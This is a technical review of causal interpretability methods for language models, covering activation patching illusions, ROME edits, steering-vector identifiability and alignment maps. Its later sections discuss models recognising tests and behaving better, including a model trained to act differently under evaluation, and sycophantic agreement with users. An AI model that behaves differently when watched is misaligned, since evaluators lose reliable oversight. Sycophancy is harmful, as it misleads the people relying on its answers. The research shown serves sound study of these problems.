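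Each patch used two prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text starting with "John and Mary". Copying the position signal from one prompt to the other should make the model complete the sentence with "John" instead of "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find two directions that do this, one in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates that were not used in the search.

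Their main measure is the decrease in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one:

decrease = 1 − (difference after the patch)/(difference before it)

Before patching, the difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. A decrease of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a negative value means the patch made the model more confident in the correct name. The table also gives the share of patches that flipped the model's prediction to the repeated name.

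| What they patched | MLP: decrease | MLP: flipped | Residual stream: decrease | Residual stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, although patching the whole layer slightly helps the model do the task. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminates most of the effect, even though that part can't influence anything by itself. In the residual stream, the same test hardly changes the result. The comparison is not exact, because every direction there can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a residual-stream direction as connected if the three name-copying heads could read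 it.

Other checks support this conclusion. The MLP's output normally depends only weakly on the order of the names, but after the patch the dependence is strong and reversed. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without any patching, the direction that most shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. The residual-stream direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it. Only the heads known to supply the position signal contribute differently to the residual-stream direction depending on the order of the names.

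They expect the illusion in any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. An MLP's output matrix can usually produce every direction in the stream, so some hidden direction will move the feature that later heads read. The feature also stays readable in the hidden activations, including the part that the output matrix ignores. Neither condition requires the layer to have learned anything about the task. To test this, they ran an MLP with random weights in the same position, patched it, and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. The search found a direction in the random MLP with an even larger effect than the one in the trained layer.

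### The link to fact editing

The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact can work even in layers that do not seem to store it. Hase and colleagues found this with ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues had published in 2022. ROME changes a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by adding a correction to an MLP layer's output matrix W.

For a hidden activation u, the correction adds (b·u)a to the layer's output, where a and b are fixed vectors. A patch along v adds (v·u′ − v·u)Wv, where W is the layer's original matrix and u′ is the activation from the other run. Both operations use one number from the hidden activation to set how far the output moves in a fixed direction. That number can come from variation in the activation that did not affect the original matrix's output.

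Makelov and colleagues looked for an activation edit that closely matched each ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, and largely succeeded in layers 20 to 35. They scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of the false answer from its starting value towards 1. Every activation edit scored below 0.001 without its null-space part. They also proved the converse, that any patch along one direction in an MLP has a weight edit with the same effect at the patched token.

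An edit is meant to change the model, so working through a dormant pathway is not a flaw. But a successful edit does not show that the edited layer stored the original fact.

They also searched for directions that swap the answers of two factual prompts, and found that these too stopped working without their null-space parts. This evidence is weaker because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer and may not work for any other fact.

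### The reply from the inventors of alignment search

That criticism comes from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object mainly to the test, which they apply to h₃, the direction in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Its vector, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 with only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction loses 80% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion under the test.

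Nothing in training forces a network's natural activations to be at right angles to the next layer's null space, the directions that have no effect on that layer's output. In the toy network, every natural activation lies along (1, 0, 1), and 90% of that vector's squared length is in the null space. A patch along this line turns the activation for 1 into exactly the natural activation for 5, yet the part of the patch outside the null space would keep only 10% of the effect. We should therefore expect a direction that follows how activations really vary to have a large null-space part. Wu and colleagues agree that the patterns Makelov and colleagues describe will be common in MLP layers, but regard them as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure.

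They also doubt that the GPT-2 experiment found anything to explain. They usually measure the share of predictions that a patch flips. The MLP direction flips 4.2%, while successful searches in their own work reach about 85%. They consider this a failed search and think no careful user of the method would have reported the direction as a feature. The logit measure can make such failures look like successes. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50% on that measure, although the model behaves as before.

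When they repeated the experiment, they got nearly the same flip rates, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also traced the position signal mainly to the attention heads of layer 8. So both sides agree that the MLP contributes little.

### How much of each argument holds up

The 80% loss depends on whether the connected part of the vector is rescaled after the split. The split shortens this part, and a patch along a shorter vector has less effect. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues rescaled the connected part to length one. Wu and colleagues mention this and state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in the toy network it removes the loss completely. The toy network has only one output, so the connected part of any direction points along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line with a vector of length one always makes the network output x′.

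| Direction in the toy network | Effect kept, without rescaling | Effect kept, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| h₃, supposedly faithful | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, supposedly illusory | 40% | 100% |

Either way, the test does not single out the illusory direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that dependence on a null space can't define an illusion, although the 80% figure exaggerates the problem for the GPT-2 experiments. In those experiments, the rescaled test clearly separated the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction, and the result also held for learned subspaces of 100 dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues split each direction into its two parts and patched both parts separately, the decrease fell from 62% to 17% in the MLP but went from 190% to 200% in the residual stream. This version removes nothing, since the space spanned by the two parts contains the original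 direction.

The flip rate is a good reason not to announce a discovery, but it is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. A decrease of 46.7% takes the odds from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is far from the near-tie in Wu and colleagues' example. Makelov and colleagues note that several components usually share a signal, so one component alone may not flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' results support this, since each attention head in layer 8 had a flip rate of 0% by itself, including the two heads whose removal from the full set did the most damage.

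Makelov and colleagues make an important concession about the toy network. Its labels depend on the choice of axes. If (1, 1, 0)/√2 is one axis, the input reaches it and the output reads from it, just as with h₃ before. One can then choose the other two axes so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. Wu and colleagues rewrite the network in a similar way, as

y = x − x + x

where the first two terms come from (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. On this description, the network contains two copies of x and one negative copy, and the patch changes one of the positive copies. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours either description.

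Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2, the equivalent change of axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, although MLPs and attention heads seem to do different jobs. They accept that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel, but they find it implausible that strong signals would cancel so exactly, let alone in every MLP layer where a search could find such a direction.

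The random-weights test is the best evidence for their view. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, yet patching it can still work, so a successful patch inside an MLP can't by itself show that the layer learned to represent the feature. Wu and colleagues' argument about geometry is compatible with this. Both descriptions lead to the same practical advice for someone who wants to know what a layer contributes, which is to search in the residual stream and check a learned direction by means other than its effect on the output.

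### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

One such check is to compare the direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation, which requires no search. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching one direction in the MLP lowers the logit difference by 46.7% but patching the whole activation raises it by 8%, patching the rest of the activation must raise it by about 55 percentage points, as far as this approximation holds.

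That does not necessarily mean the network contains an opposing mechanism. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises h₂ by 2, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 2. The second patch opposes the first only by undoing a change that never occurs when the network runs normally.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation does not identify illusions, however. The illusory direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz studied six small models and found that directions from alignment search had a larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The usual training objective rewards the search for moving the output as far as possible.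 When they trained the search to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared.

Patching the learned direction had a significant positive effect at 4,300 of the sites where patching the whole activation did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call them illusions or latent structure. Their comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site, which is often what researchers want to know.

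### Patches that connect unrelated features

A patch can work through a pathway the network does not normally use even without a null space. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with any causally unrelated direction that changes the output. The network may use both directions, but for different purposes.

One clear example uses a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Researchers trained a search on the language model Pythia-1B to find a patch from "The woman next to the counter" that would make the model produce "are" in a sentence about a man, and it succeeded in many layers. Every subject was singular, so the direction for verb number hardly needed to vary across these sentences, though the model does use it on other text. The patch turned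 the difference in gender into a change in number.

Strong results required a slightly more flexible search than usual, one that can also stretch and skew two of the coordinates after the rotation. An ordinary patch can pass on at most half of a difference, while stretching can amplify a small difference as much as necessary. Rotations alone had some effect but did not work consistently. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations alone can create the same kind of false feature under stricter conditions.

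A more realistic case is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of two-digit sums correctly and might store whether to carry a one. The flexible search found a plane in which a patch could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as patching a real carry variable would. But sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, while movement along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. Removing the plane reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, though the paper acknowledges that backup mechanisms might have compensated. In further tests, the search could also link the carry direction to changes other than 10, which have no use in addition.

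This answers part of Wu and colleagues' objection. The feature now counts as false because the patch connects things the network keeps apart, not because the feature relies on a null space. But it is hard to say when two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues offer two signs, that the concepts are unrelated in the data or that moving along one direction does not affect how the network responds to the other, but no general definition. Gender and verb number are easy to judge, while the answer for a carry digit depends on how the model actually adds.

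### Separating directions that move together

Subspace patching assumes that any value along one direction can be combined with any value along the others. This assumption fails in the toy example. The directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are orthogonal but not independent, because both have the value x/√2 on every input x. Their effects on the output therefore always cancel. The patch sets one value to 5/√2 and leaves the other at 1/√2, a combination that no input produces, so the effects no longer cancel and the output changes.

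Huang and Hahn argue that their search for subspaces with low mutual information avoids this problem, because the split behind the illusion has very high mutual information. The toy network has an independent split between the line along (1, 0, 1) and everything at right angles to it, where the activation is always 0. Patching along that line turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), which is a natural activation.

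However, this standard also rules out patching h₃. Since h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input, patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. The mismatch between h₁ and h₃ does not affect predictions of the output, because the output does not depend on h₁.

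## What a successful edit does and does not show

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations and the model becomes more polite, with no obvious side effects. If many other vectors would have worked equally well, the result gives no reason to single out this one as the model's representation of politeness.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't single out one vector. For small edits, the change in the output logits is approximately linear:

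change in logits ≈ αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes as the activation moves along each coordinate. If a vector v₀ lies in the null space of J, then Jv₀ = 0, and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first two of three coordinates, steering with (1, 2, 0) and steering with (1, 2, 50) produce the same output.

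The algebra is correct, but J may have no null space. A language model has tens of thousands of logits and usually only a few thousand activation dimensions, so every direction could affect some logit. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ must lie in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null space is large in practice and that different prompts share it.

If a researcher measures only one score, many different steering vectors will change it equally. Suppose that adding a vector v changes a politeness score by r·v, where r is a fixed read-out vector. Any other vector with the same dot product with r changes the score by the same amount, so 4,095 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional activation space remain free. Each additional score, including a measure of side effects, can remove another dimension and so narrow down which vectors could explain the result.

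### Weaknesses in the evidence

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. They treated every direction in which activations did not vary noticeably as having no effect on the output. Activations varied noticeably in about 60 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and in 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5 3B. But some of the other directions may be dormant. If each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 directions of variation. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the low-variation directions are the null space of J.

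In their main test, Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment. They added a random vector of length one at right angles to each, and used classifiers to score each model's answers to 100 prompts. They compared the scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible. The average d over ten random vectors was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model.

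The paper doesn't report the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a vector of length one turns it by less than 6 degrees and makes it 0.5% longer, so the test would compare two almost identical edits. Two random samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by a d of about 0.11 on average, which is close to the d the paper found.

Another test added vectors as long as v and measured the logits directly. The added vectors moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. If most directions lay in the null space, these figures would be close to zero.

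Venkatesh and Kurapath stress instead that adding the orthogonal vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the first change to the second was between 0.47 and 0.73. But replacing v moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding the orthogonal vector does, so the ratio would be 0.71 even if the logits responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, as one would expect if removing v changes the logits more than adding a random vector does.

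One vector came from contrast pairs, and the other was the first principal component, the direction along which activations varied most on the same prompts. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but surprisingly, the outputs differed by a d of only 0.19. The paper describes these vectors as nearly opposite, although the angle between them is about 123 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to 180 degrees.

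There is also reason to doubt that either vector had much effect. A principal component has no preferred sign, so the calculation could just as well have returned the opposite vector, which in the linear approximation has the opposite effect. If the contrast vector had a substantial effect, it could match only one of these two. A comparison with the unsteered model would show whether the vectors worked. The paper plots trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3 and states that steering worked, but it gives no effect size relative to no steering.

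In a test on three sets of prompts, the effect size d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness when the prompts resembled those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this result to more variable classifier scores. But more variable scores have a larger standard deviation, which lowers d.

The experiments therefore don't establish that very different vectors usually have the same effect. Still, a vector's success doesn't prove that the network itself uses that direction. Recorded activations can provide some of the missing evidence. If natural activations move along v when a text becomes more polite but never move along v₀, a researcher has a reason to prefer v to v + v₀, even if both edits work equally well.

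### Matching a network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search tests a more detailed claim, that a network's internal steps correspond to those of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether this extra detail reduces false matches depends on how freely the researcher may transform the activation before swapping parts of it. The original method allows only rotations, but one could use any reversible function, which the paper calls an alignment map.

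Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. It stores each input as a single number h, and its later layers only check whether h is 4. The table shows two possible maps from inputs to h.

| Input (a, b) | h | First map: a, b | Second map: whether a = b, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

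With the first map, the network matches an algorithm that computes "a and b". With the second, it matches an algorithm that first checks whether the bits are equal, then outputs 1 if they are equal and a is 1. For example, the second map represents the input (1, 0) as (0, 1). Replacing the first value with the one for the input (0, 0) gives (1, 1), which corresponds to h = 4 under the map. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm would, and every other swap works too. Yet the equality check happens only in the map, and no part of the network performs it.

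Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network in this way, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task

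Under these assumptions, each activation comes from only one input. A complex enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from the activation, then convert each swapped combination of variables into an activation that produces the predicted answer.

Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice, using small reversible neural networks, and tested them on the indirect object task in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The swaps were almost perfectly accurate even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

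The choice of map also affects conclusions about where a network stores information. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, but non-linear maps worked equally well in all three. The linear results alone would suggest that the third layer no longer stores the intermediate results separately.

### What would prevent false matches

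Restricting the search to linear maps blocks the general proof, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and it doesn't prevent every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found linear maps that connected unrelated features, such as a subject's gender and the verb's number. Another map used a review's topic, food or entertainment, to control its sentiment.

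They also offer a way to recognise such cases. They moved activations to many points in the plane that the search found and recorded the output at each. For genuine subject–verb agreement, natural activations for singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and those for plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs. For the false features, both groups lay in an area within which moving an activation did not change the output. To change the output, an edit had to push the activation out of that area, at right angles to the difference between the groups.

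Another safeguard, which doesn't require the map to be linear, is to test it on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. A map that had memorised what to do with particular names would fail like this. Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with a single layer.

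In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the approach but accept that any match depends on which maps are allowed. They argue that researchers should choose these maps by considering generalisation and prediction. They also give three conditions for part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property.

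Researchers could also use the last condition to test steering vectors. Suppose a model mistakes a sarcastic review for praise. If a direction represents the model's judgment of sentiment, the activation along it should indicate praise, even though the review is negative. If the activation indicates criticism instead, the model's response must depend on something else.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

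The difference between changing a behaviour and explaining it matters in safety testing. Models sometimes recognise that a prompt is part of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. To test this, researchers steer against a direction for evaluation awareness and check whether the model becomes less safe. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 among the studies in which such steering changed safety-related behaviour.

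If a model steered to suppress its recognition of a test refuses fewer harmful requests, it may have refused partly because it recognised the test. The steering vector may also overlap with the refusal direction, as vectors for several unrelated traits do, and weaken refusal directly. That direct effect would violate Woodward's condition that an ideal intervention should affect the outcome only through its target.

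Feng and colleagues used ordinary steering against evaluation awareness in QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The steering reduced refusal on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, but only slightly reduced how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested.

They then edited individual neurons, the hidden numbers inside MLP layers. They chose the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, and fixed each at its average for the other sentences. Before the edit, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. After they fixed 5,000 neurons, at most 1.4% did. Fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

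Refusal also fell, even on questions where the reasoning mentioned no test either before or after the edit. On these questions, the refusal rate was 56.5% without the edit, 46.4% with 30,000 selected neurons fixed and 54.5% with random neurons fixed. Removing sentences about testing can't explain this decrease, because the unedited reasoning contained none.

To find out how much of the effect was a direct change to refusal, Feng and colleagues repeated the edit while protecting the refusal direction. If r is that direction, with length one, and Δ is the change that the edit makes to an MLP layer's output, they applied only

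Δ − (Δ·r)r

The model still almost never mentioned being tested, but refusal partly recovered. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, they divided the decrease in refusal into three parts:

| Source of the decrease | Share |
|---|---|
| Removing sentences about being tested | 4–10% |
| Changing the activation along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Everything else, including any unspoken awareness | 39–47% |

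So about half of the decrease may have little to do with awareness. The two parts aren't entirely separate, though. The refusal direction, r, comes from comparing requests the model refused with requests it answered. If the refused requests also looked more like tests, r would contain some evaluation awareness, and protecting r would protect that too.

The last share is also only an upper limit on the role of unspoken awareness, because it includes any unrelated changes. Feng and colleagues used a probe to look for such awareness before the model wrote any reasoning. The probe's score fell by 1.98 when they fixed 30,000 selected neurons and by 1.07 when they fixed random ones, so more than half of the decrease might not depend on which neurons they chose.

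Studies of this kind need more than random vectors as controls. A random vector of the same length tests whether a large change to the activations disrupts the model in general, but it barely overlaps with the refusal direction. A better control would have the same component along the refusal direction as the awareness vector but otherwise be unrelated to evaluation awareness. If it reduced refusal by as much as the awareness vector did, the experiment would provide no evidence that awareness had made the model safer.

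A gentler edit, which fixed only 1,000 neurons, was more selective. Mentions of testing on AgentHarm fell substantially, while refusal stayed near its original level. This could mean that awareness has little effect on refusal, or that the model still recognised the tests but no longer wrote about them. Steering is easier to interpret in a model that researchers have trained to behave differently in tests, because they know how it behaves elsewhere. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues in which steering made such a model act more as it does in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a cue that it was a test.

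### Steering against sycophancy

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy may reduce agreement of every kind, including agreement with true statements. This can happen because researchers often build such vectors by comparing activations from answers that agree with the user and answers that disagree.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tests for this by presenting both sides of each topic. The user claims in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another the reverse. A model that agrees both times is probably deferring to the user. On factual topics, the model should agree that the Earth is round and disagree that it is flat, and a vector that reduces only sycophancy should change neither answer.

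Buchan steered Llama 3 8B with the difference between its average activations before it disagreed and before it agreed. The prompts covered 25 topics and asked the model to answer like a friend in casual conversation.

| Statements | Agreement before steering | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Topics where the model agreed with both sides | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| True statements on well-established facts | 95.7% | 14.3% |

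The vector mainly reduced sycophantic agreement, but it also made the model less likely to affirm true statements, such as "vaccines do not cause autism". A test with only false statements would not have shown this, because the model already rejected almost all of them.

The side effect also depended on the wording of the prompt, and was largest where there was least sycophancy to remove. At half the strength, steering reduced agreement with true statements by only 3% when the prompt asked for a friendly chat. With a neutral prompt, agreement fell from 100% to 70%. Before any steering, the neutral prompt had already reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics to 5%.

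The vector may push every answer equally towards disagreement. Buchan argues that it can't, because sycophantic and factual agreement started at similar rates and fell by very different amounts. But similar rates close to 100% can correspond to very different log-odds. Log-odds of 4 and 10 both give agreement rates above 98%, and lowering both by 6 would reduce the first rate to 12% and leave the second at 98%. An equal push could therefore have had unequal effects if the model agreed less firmly about cats than about the shape of the Earth. Measuring the log-odds of "yes" against "no" would help to settle whether the push is equal.

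General disruption is a less likely explanation. When Buchan steered in a random direction on some of the statements, the reductions for sycophantic and factual agreement differed by only 7.3 percentage points, compared with 74.6 for the real vector.

The activations before sycophantic and factual agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering vector had nearly equal components in both. Buchan takes this as evidence that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that steering with this vector can't make use of the difference. However, the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones included vaccines and the moon landing, so the different subspaces may reflect the subject matter. Comparing both kinds of agreement on the same topics would separate the two explanations.

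A developer could reasonably use this vector to reduce flattery in casual conversation, after checking how many correct answers the model loses. Calling it the model's sycophancy direction would be a mistake because it changes agreement more broadly. The results also come mainly from one model. In Mistral 7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which is too little for a useful test of selectivity.

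### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind causal claims like these. They distinguish validation, which measures what happened after an edit, from identification, which explains why the result supports one mechanism over its rivals. For instance, a large patching effect identifies the pathway a network normally uses only if the patch didn't work through a dormant one. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature can show that the feature affects behaviour, but not that the autoencoder found the network's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

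Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a validation measure where they should have stated such an assumption. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and only one person classified them.

In a second audit, two people classified each of 30 papers from its title, abstract and publication details. They agreed only weakly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Between 19 and 26 papers used validation measures in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves the disagreements. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but one can't tell from an abstract whether the main text has one. The audits are therefore better evidence that the problem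 exists in prominent work than of how common it is.

They propose that authors who make causal claims should:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal
2. name the strategy that supports it
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them
4. for each main assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a description of what would count against it
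5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu answer that the norm applies only to papers that make causal claims. Others may worry that the sections will become boilerplate, and Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers distinguish real tests from formulaic statements. This risk is serious because assumptions are much easier to state than to test. For example, researchers could easily state that their vector affects refusal only through evaluation awareness. The experiment that protected the refusal direction was useful because it tested that assumption.

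### Which tests each claim needs

The tests a researcher needs depend on the claim they want to make, and a developer who only needs to control the model can skip many of them. Each row of the table applies to an edit that has already had the intended effect.

| Claim | What remains uncertain | Extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the edit reliably produces the desired behaviour | Whether it works on new prompts and what else it changes | Compare it with no edit and with random vectors of the same length. Measure related behaviour, including on unusual and adversarial prompts. |
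| Causal relevance: the network normally uses this part of the activation for the behaviour | Whether the edit created an effect that does not occur on natural inputs | Patch in values from natural runs, and ablate the part. If ablation has no effect, ablate suspected backups as well. |
| Location: this layer or component carries the information | Whether the edit used a dormant pathway, or the search found a false match | Compare the effect with that of patching the whole component. Repeat the search with random weights, and test the result on new kinds of input. |
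| Representation of one concept: this direction stands for the concept and nothing else | Whether the direction also contains related concepts | Check that natural activations along it follow the model's judgment, including its mistakes. Measure behaviour that should stay the same, such as agreement with true statements, and repeat the edit without known overlaps. |
| Separate mechanisms: the network can change two features independently | Whether one feature affects the other, or their effects interact | Edit each feature alone and both together, from several starting points. Measure both concepts each time, and look for natural inputs with every combination of values. |
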